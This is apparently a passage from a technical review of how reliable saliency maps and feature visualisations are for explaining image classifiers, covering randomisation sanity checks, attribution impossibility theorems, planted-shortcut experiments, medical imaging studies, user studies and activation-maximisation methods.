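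Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by removing the multiplication from Integrated Gradients, which leaves only the average slope. On an Inception network, the maps then looked random after the weights in a few layers were randomised, and SSIM was almost half its value with the multiplication. Without the multiplication, however, the attributions no longer add up to the change in score.

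Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the test on text, using a version of the language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights with or without the multiplication. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and the lists have no visible outline for the multiplication to preserve. They conclude that results for images do not carry over directly to text. But the contrast arises partly because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. With signed rank correlation, the typical value was near zero for both.

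### Does the choice of task decide the result?

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then look similar even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on, so the similarity may come from the task rather than the method. They suspect a milder form of the problem in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre.

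One study used tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In the first, each image showed a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image paired a photograph from one group of categories, such as espresso, with a photograph from a second group, such as baboon, and the correct label was always the category from the first group. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, while those of random networks covered both objects. By this standard, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass.

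The evidence consists of example maps that the reader judges by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights entirely. It is less helpful to someone with an ordinary photograph of one object, where the maps of trained and random networks look alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if both methods pass a careful version of the test, the test may be "too weak" a requirement to tell methods apart.

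### Surviving activations and noisy maps

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good map must depend on the weights, but object to how the parameter test measures this. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

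Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues proved a result for a single unit with random incoming weights. Suppose that one group of its inputs has activations at least K times as large as those of another group of the same size. The chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is then at most

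½ − arctan(K)/π

For K = 10 this is about 3 per cent. The network's answer may be worthless by then, but the same regions of the image still dominate it, and an accurate map will show them. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising the weights in a late layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should change little.

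Their other objection is that the test rewards noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method simply outputs random numbers, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The method gets a nearly perfect result without consulting the network at all. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from its speckle.

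Binder and colleagues also compared the parameter test with a test on the trained network, in which they blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the class probability fell. The methods ranked differently on the two tests. On the blurring test, Guided Backpropagation outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on three networks. This is only partial evidence that Guided Backpropagation reflects what the network has learned, because blurring a patch removes its edges, and a method that marks strong edges could do well without depending much on the weights. But the disagreement between the tests supports their advice to use the parameter test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods.

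### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these faults. One of their remedies was to randomise the layers from the bottom up. On ImageNet, randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to chance, but the maps changed faster when randomisation went from the bottom up. Guided Backpropagation's maps, which had seemed almost unaffected, now clearly depended on the weights.

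Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did considerably worse on this version of the test, while Guided Backpropagation's result barely changed, as one would expect if noise had improved the first two methods' earlier results.

Efficient MPRT stops comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in a map into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting distribution, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase when all the weights are random:

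(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The score is based on the idea that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered. Guided Backpropagation scores higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 ranking. This score also has a flaw, because entropy does not depend on where in the image the values lie. A speckled map could change into a completely different speckled map and the score would be about zero.

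Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods. All of them changed to some degree when the weights did, so all pass the yes-or-no check. But all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best. Maps of random numbers, included as a control, ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still. The researchers also rated the tests on a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, Smooth MPRT 0.53 to 0.69, and Efficient MPRT 0.55 to 0.74, a modest improvement.

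Researchers have since used Efficient MPRT on satellite and aerial images, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025). The older version is still used too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its known shortcomings.

### Results from 2026

Recent results still vary with the measure and the data. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map built into a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the brightest tenths of the old and new maps had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which alone would suggest that the method had failed the test. Cosine similarity is almost certain to be high for two smooth maps without negative values, whatever they highlight.

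*GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting model at once. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both performed well in this test, in contrast to the earlier results on images.

SmoothGrad did less well on a network that identifies crop diseases. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports that the map's rank correlation with the original was still 0.75 after the output layer's weights were randomised, and 0.81 after the next block's were too. The figures for Grad-CAM were 0.39 and 0.37. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. A milder interpretation is possible under Binder and colleagues' argument, because most of the network was still intact after those two steps. When every layer was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

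*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates the map from the calculation behind it. The paper treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network's units and measures the distance between two networks' distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no paths. For one of its methods, applied to a vision transformer, the distributions before and after randomisation were about as far apart as those of two random networks. Yet the maps before and after still had a rank correlation of 0.45 when compared by absolute value. The calculation depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method reduced it to one number per pixel. The paper says that the failure of the map "stands", and a person looking at the map cannot see the paths.

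### What a pass shows

A method that passes these tests produces different maps for a trained and an untrained network. Its maps must differ in this way to support a semantic claim, because what a network represents depends on what it has learned. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

A method can pass both the parameter test and the label test even if its maps contain no usable information about what the network has learned. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and overlay the resulting numbers on the image. It would pass the parameter test because changing a single weight changes the whole map. It would also pass the label test because training on shuffled labels produces different weights.

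Real methods are much better than this, but the tests don't measure how much better. They compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing or has memorised arbitrary labels, not with one that has learned a different property. A network that has learned to detect eyes and one that has learned to detect dark discs can have identical maps.

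## Can saliency maps show which property a network relies on?

To tell whether a network relies on eyes or on dark discs, an investigator has to know how its output would change on images other than the one being explained. Several theorems limit what attributions can reveal about these changes, even about whether the output would rise or fall. In practice, saliency maps have exposed some of the shortcuts that researchers planted in networks, but have missed others.

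### What attributions leave open

Take two models with a single input:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A complete method must assign the whole change in output to the only input, so it gives x an attribution of 1 in both models at x = 1. If x increases to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 but the output of g falls to 0.88. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether the output will rise or fall.

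An attribution of zero can also mislead. Let h(x) be the larger of x and 1 − x. Since h equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, its attribution is 0. But near x = 1, h is identical to f, so it rises just as fast.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

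Suppose an investigator has two hypotheses about what happens when one input moves within a distance δ of its present value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For any decision rule that uses only the attributions,

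specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution value. Two models can therefore have the same attributions even though one model's output rises near the input and the other's falls. A rule that sees only the attributions can't tell these models apart, so if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. Its chances of being right about each add up to 1, the same as for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5), so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

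The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

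The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change the decision, for example by working out whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure. The other is checking for a spurious feature, for example by testing whether the output responds at all to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

Training may never produce the models in the proof, so a worst-case theorem doesn't show that maps of trained networks are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't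 cover, did much better on some of the tables but were also close to chance on images. People usually read maps for whole regions, but the image experiments changed single pixels, so they don't show how well maps do on regions, although the theorem extends to groups of inputs.

The plain gradient does distinguish f from g, since its values at x = 1 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always succeeds if the change in question is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on altered inputs. To check whether the output depends on one pixel, an investigator can give the pixel n random values within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the pixel, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

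1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, a 5 per cent range for the pixel and a 1 per cent change in the output, this formula gives 92 per cent after only five runs. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90 per cent.

### Robustness and retraining

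An attribution method is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. It provides recourse if it always points to a change that would alter the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no single method can do both.

For example, suppose a lender grants loans of up to £10,000 and loans of £20,000 or more, but nothing in between, and applicants can change their request by at most £6,000. Someone asking for £13,000 can only get a loan by asking for less, so the attribution should be negative. Someone asking for £17,000 can only get one by asking for more, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes smoothly, it is zero at some request between the two, and an applicant making that request gets no recommendation to change it, even though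 a change would succeed. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One remedy they discuss is to return several attributions at once, which here would mean both "ask for less" and "ask for more".

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a network can use either, and chance in training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no importance ranking that puts every pair of such inputs in order can be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining. Suppose retraining can produce one model that relies more on input A and another that relies more on input B. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, but a faithful one must put A above B for the first and B above A for the second. They wrote the proof in Lean, a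 language in which a computer checks every step.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings of input variables that changed between training runs. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1 per cent, but produced ties between interchangeable inputs. The survey ranked variables over whole datasets and did not examine heat maps of single photographs, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so heat maps could be unstable in the same way. The attributions may all be correct, because the retrained models may rely on different inputs. An investigator therefore can't assume that a finding about one network holds for another with the same design and training data.

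### Networks that must use a planted feature

Nobody has a list of the properties an ordinary image classifier uses, so researchers test maps on networks for which they know part of the answer. They train these networks on data with a planted shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task, such as a watermark on every picture of one class. An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), used models for which the relative importance of certain features was known, and found that some methods tended to rate unimportant features as important.

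A network may ignore a planted shortcut if it can do the task without one, and a map that doesn't highlight the shortcut would then be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by making everything else in the image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept or flipped each label at random, and then altered every image whose resulting label was positive. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time, so any network with near 100 per cent accuracy had to be using it.

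Of 100 networks, 70 had an accuracy above 95 per cent. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of attribution that fell in the region R where the alteration could appear:

share = Σ_{i in R} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. A correct map should have a share near 100 per cent. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none came close consistently. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69 per cent, but the region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so an evenly grey map would have scored 40.

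Maps usually located a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, although its absence was just as informative to the network. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when there is none. Methods that hide parts of the image can easily remove a watermark but not add a missing one. The maps were no better at locating fainter alterations, and SHAP was worse at locating fainter watermarks, although people most need help with artefacts they can't see.

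*AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic test settings for even more control. It acknowledges that these may look primitive compared with real datasets, but presents them as a laboratory check before a method is used in practice. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

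### Known and unknown shortcuts

The researchers in the bird experiments knew where to look, but someone auditing a hospital's network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared these two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class.

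To confirm that the networks used these signals, they added each signal to images from other classes. This changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85 per cent of the time in their "spurious" networks, compared with less than 10 per cent in their "normal" networks.

When an image contained the tag, the maps of a spurious network highlighted it, but the maps of a normal network often did too. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

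| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, maps from the two kinds of network scored almost the same, and the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network wasn't using it. The ideal map is blank outside the tag, so any mostly blank map may gain some SSIM, which would raise all the scores. Even so, a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network relied on it. The maps were even less useful for the background blur, which none of the methods reliably indicated even when the researchers knew it was there.

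Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, to simulate an auditor who doesn't know about it. They concluded that these maps gave no clear sign of the shortcut. They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5, and only some had been warned about possible spurious signals.

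Without a warning, people who saw only a spurious network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3. The maps apparently raised some doubt, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps of a normal network gave it a median of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection, and the median stayed at 3 even with a warning. The only group to reject the spurious network had a warning and a different tool, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines in advance.

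*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this conclusion is too general and that some methods may be effective. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown spurious signals.

Saliency maps seem able to reveal a shortcut in an image that lacks it for some tasks but not others. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. Grad-CAM on a misclassified test image did not show the cause of the error, because the patch was in the training images but not in the test image. The paper proposes tracing a prediction back to regions of the training images, and the resulting maps highlighted the patch.

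A textbook demonstration had a different outcome. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to tell cats from cars. Every training image of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent on test images with the square and 63 per cent on images without it. A second network, trained without the square, scored 83.5 and 86.5 per cent respectively.

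On test images with the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square 100 per cent of the time for the first network and 0 per cent for the second. For gradient maps, the figures were 96 and 0 per cent. In this experiment, unlike the one with dogs, a bright spot on the square was therefore good evidence that the network relied on it, and the drop in accuracy without the square confirmed this. When the square was missing, the brightest point of the first network's Grad-CAM map still fell in the empty corner 92 per cent of the time, and that of its gradient map did so 56 per cent of the time. With only two classes and the square always in the same place, an empty corner is itself evidence for "cat".

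Birchfield warns that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check". But an auditor who didn't know about the white square might still become suspicious if many maps highlighted an empty corner.

### Patterns across many maps

Several methods look for such repetition systematically. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped maps into clusters, which people then inspected for signs of shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments and collects the average saliency of every segment in one table. On artificially modified ImageNet photographs and on the BAR dataset, the tables revealed shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. This is useful because someone viewing single maps may never look at an affected image.

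The clearest success at finding unknown shortcuts is in audio classification. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for recurring concepts in explanations of when the evidence for a classification occurs in a recording. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly described three of the four. For the fourth, a planted wind sound, it reported only "a continuous sound". It did not report shortcuts in networks that had learned none.

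The wind example also shows the difference between finding a location and naming a property. Wind was correctly described as a continuous sound, but that description also fits the hum of a refrigerator. Someone who acted on it wouldn't know whether to remove recordings with wind or with any steady noise. An audio language model produced the names in this method, and *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* predicts that better models will detect subtler correlations.

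Investigators who suspect a particular shortcut can train another network to detect it and compare the two networks' saliency maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how the networks rank the regions of an image. If a network that diagnoses disease is using a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, it should rank the regions in much the same order as a network trained to predict that attribute. Similar rankings are evidence that the two networks use the same regions, but different properties can occupy the same region, as the eye and the dark disc do.

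Investigators can use a saliency map to decide what to test, then intervene to check whether the network relies on a suspected shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to find regions that contribute to the shortcut or to the real task, and examines whether intervening on those regions, in the image or inside the network, changes performance. When the suspected shortcut can be removed, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the predictions for pairs of images with and without it.

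### Medical images

Medical researchers often check whether saliency maps highlight the anatomy that doctors think a diagnosis should be based on. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 images. The average overlap was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match, and the brightest point fell on the lesion 91 per cent of the time. The maps missed or barely marked the lesion in only three to five cases, mostly very small or faint nodules.

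This is good evidence that the network's output depended on the lesion region, but it doesn't show which property mattered, such as brightness, outline or texture.

Three radiologists also read the scans twice, first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they needed about 25 per cent less time. But they had already seen the scans once, so familiarity could account for some of the improvement. Giving half the readers the maps first would separate the two effects.

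In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 95 per cent corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. They also noticed attention to artefacts in 9 per cent. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review can't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong. Some of the correct answers may also have depended on artefacts. *PulmoX-Net* describes Grad-CAM as coarse localisation and warns against treating it as a definitive annotation of disease.

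Another chest X-ray study used maps to rule out shortcuts. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 random images and found them generally brightest over the lungs. It concluded that the model "did not take into account shortcuts or spurious correlations" that might be present at the borders.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. An average over 200 images can hide a tag that appears in ten of them. A shortcut may also lie within the lungs or be spread over the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, and a scanner may leave traces throughout an image. In their own experiments, the maps did not reliably show that a network was using a blurred background. To rule out a shortcut at the borders, the researchers could have cropped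 or replaced the borders and checked whether the predictions changed.

### Do maps help people predict a network?

If saliency maps show which property a network uses, people who study them should get better at predicting the network's output on new images. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network could recognise 20 kinds of object, and participants predicted whether it would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs.

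Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar images along with the network's correct and incorrect results. Half of them also saw saliency maps for these images. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. Participants earned an extra 50 pence for every correct answer.

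They were right 60.7 per cent of the time with maps and 55.1 per cent without, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

When people listed what the network was sensitive to, those who saw maps were also more likely to mention the features the maps highlighted. But knowing that the network responds to a horse's legs may not be enough to predict whether it will recognise a horse whose legs are half hidden. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may also draw attention away from properties they rarely highlight. They recommend looking beyond explanations of single images.

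Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME. Ribeiro's group deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted it less after seeing which regions LIME selected. Alqaraawi's group questions whether the result would carry over to a more complex network, because snow is easy to see and name and there were only two classes.

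*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Some found benefits, but many found that the maps made no difference or reduced performance. Maps helped more often when the task was about the network, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, than when people had to classify the images themselves. In tasks about the network, maps usually helped only when it was wrong. When people classified images, maps helped mainly when the network was right, which suggests that people risk copying its mistakes.

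The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference. Automated quality scores and people's own opinions both poorly predicted how useful the maps were in practice. According to Müller, maps often increased people's trust in a network without improving how well people and the network performed together.

### Similar predictions, different maps

Researchers sometimes use a network's saliency maps to study how people judge images. If the network predicts human judgements well, its maps might show which parts of an image those judgements depend on. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this idea with 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, meaning how real they looked.

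Re Depaolini and Hasson took six image networks, kept their trained weights fixed, and added a small trainable part to each that predicted people's average rating. The correlations between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. People's ratings are inconsistent, which limits any network to a correlation of about 0.82. Re Depaolini and Hasson then trained ten versions of each network and compared their maps.

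The ten versions of each design had similar Grad-CAM maps, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Some of this agreement is expected because the versions shared all their weights except those in the small added part. Between designs, Grad-CAM maps had only low to moderate correlations, and maps made by masking patches of the image had correlations near zero for almost every pair of networks. Even Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions matched human ratings almost equally well (0.62 and 0.63), had clearly different maps.

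The maps may all be accurate, because the networks may use different parts of the images. In that case, at most some of the networks use the parts that people use, and we can't tell which ones from their success at predicting the ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people reach their judgements.

Two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, seem to have tracked image quality rather than authenticity itself. People had also rated the technical quality of the images, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the authenticity ratings. After Re Depaolini and Hasson statistically removed the effect of quality from both the authenticity ratings and the networks' predictions, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM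 maps highlighted different locations from the other networks' maps, but these differences didn't show that the VGG networks relied on quality. The researchers found this by comparing the networks' predictions with the quality ratings, which required no maps.

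## How does feature visualisation work, and does it help people predict a unit?

A saliency map explains a network's response to an existing image, but researchers can make a feature visualisation for any unit without first choosing a photograph. If the visualisation shows what the unit responds to, people who study it should be able to predict the unit's response to new photographs. In several controlled experiments, people predicted better with visualisations than without them, but no better than people who had looked at photographs that activate the unit.

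### Climbing the gradient

The basic method, activation maximisation, uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but to change the image. A computer fills an image x with random noise, runs it through the trained network and records a(x), the activation of the chosen unit. It then calculates the gradient of a with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

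x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed, and the computer repeats the step many times. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image.

The quantity a can be a unit's activation at one position, a channel's average activation over all positions, or a class score. For classes, they preferred the score to the probability because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make other classes less likely.

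Without further constraints, the method produces an image full of noise and very fine patterns. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, although they don't occur in real photographs. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The patterns seem to arise partly because many networks skip or merge positions between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

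A made-up example shows how such patterns can take over. Suppose that the score for "beagle" is

score = p + 3q

where p is the strength of a fur texture in the image and q the strength of a checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. In photographs, p ranges from 0 to 1 but q never exceeds 0.01. Fur can therefore add up to 1 to the score and the checkerboard at most 0.03, so for photographs the score is practically a measure of fur. Gradient ascent isn't limited to photographs. If both patterns can reach a strength of 1, it raises both to 1, and three quarters of the final score of 4 comes from the checkerboard.

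### What each constraint adds

The simplest remedy is to favour smooth images. The computer maximises a(x) − λ·R(x), where R measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example, a penalty of λq² makes 3/(2λ) the best strength for the checkerboard, so setting λ = 15 reduces that strength to 0.1. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both remedies also suppress sharp edges, which a unit may respond to.

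Another remedy is to alter the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still raise the score when altered can grow. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. A shift of one pixel turns the light squares of the checkerboard dark, so the score becomes p − 3q. The score averages p over many random shifts, so the checkerboard no longer raises it. Fur has larger shapes, which a small shift hardly changes.

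A third technique relies on the fact that an image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The computer adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, on a scale that makes fine waves grow slowly. If the checkerboard grows a hundred times more slowly than before, its strength is only 0.03 when the fur reaches 1. The technique doesn't change the best possible image, so with enough steps the checkerboard would catch up. *Feature Visualization* reports that its images were still improving slowly when the process stopped, and notes that it is hard to tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also changes which image it ends at.

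The strongest constraint short of using real photographs is a learned image prior. Researchers train a second network to generate realistic images, then search only among the images it can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generator. For example, if the generator's training images showed fur only on dogs, it may produce a whole dog for a unit that responds only to fur.

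Dataset examples are real photographs, and their weakness is that properties occur together in photographs. The images that most activate a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, so a viewer can't easily tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. They also saw an advantage in dataset examples, which show varied images across a range of activations, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme image.

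To get more variety, they generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit in a late layer, this produced images of several kinds of ball. But the term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

Researchers developed these constraints over about eight years. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced the technique in 2009 with almost no constraints. In 2015, different groups added the smoothness penalty, blurring and random shifts, and in 2016 Nguyen and colleagues searched among the outputs of an image generator. The 2017 article combined random alterations with wave strengths and made the technique popular. Neuroscientists have also applied it to networks that predict brain responses.

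### How much of the picture comes from the constraint?

In the example, maximising the same score can produce a picture of a checkerboard or of fur, depending on the penalty. The checkerboard shows what would raise the score most, and the fur shows what raises it in photographs. If a researcher publishes only the fur picture, readers can't tell from it that a different penalty would have produced a checkerboard.

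Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested the 2017 method on a vision transformer with and without its random alterations. With the alterations, the images gave the target class an average score of 3.2. Without them, the score was 12.4, but the images were less like natural images. Their own method showed the same trade-off, with a score of about 5 with random cropping and noise and 11.7 without. The more readable images therefore activate the unit much less strongly than other images can.

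An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers also optimise the procedure itself, keeping the changes that make the images easier to understand. The essay compares this to a scientist who tries many analyses until one gives a significant result. Such work is useful for exploration, but it can't test whether units learn features that people can understand, because the procedure was selected to produce understandable images. Removing fine patterns from the images may also remove something the unit uses, since no one has conclusively shown that these patterns play no part in how networks classify real photographs.

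However, the constraints can't explain everything in the pictures. Researchers usually apply the same constraints to every unit in a network, so if one unit consistently produces pictures of balls and another produces pictures of fur, the difference must come from the units. A consistent difference between two units' pictures is therefore good evidence that the units respond to different things, even though a clear picture is only weak evidence that a unit has a clear meaning.

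### Methods for newer networks

The 2017 method worked well on InceptionV1, but its images for larger networks and vision transformers contain far more fine detail than natural photographs do. The method of Fel and colleagues, MACO, addresses this by separating each wave's magnitude (its strength) from its phase (where its crests fall):

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r holds the magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to form an image. MACO fixes r at its average over natural images and adjusts only φ. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so adjusting φ can still produce shapes, while fixing r prevents fine patterns from filling the image. EfficientNet, a different network, classified 88 per cent of the images that MACO produced for one vision transformer as the intended class, compared with 25 per cent for the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images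 don't necessarily explain a network well. An image may need magnitudes that are unusual in natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

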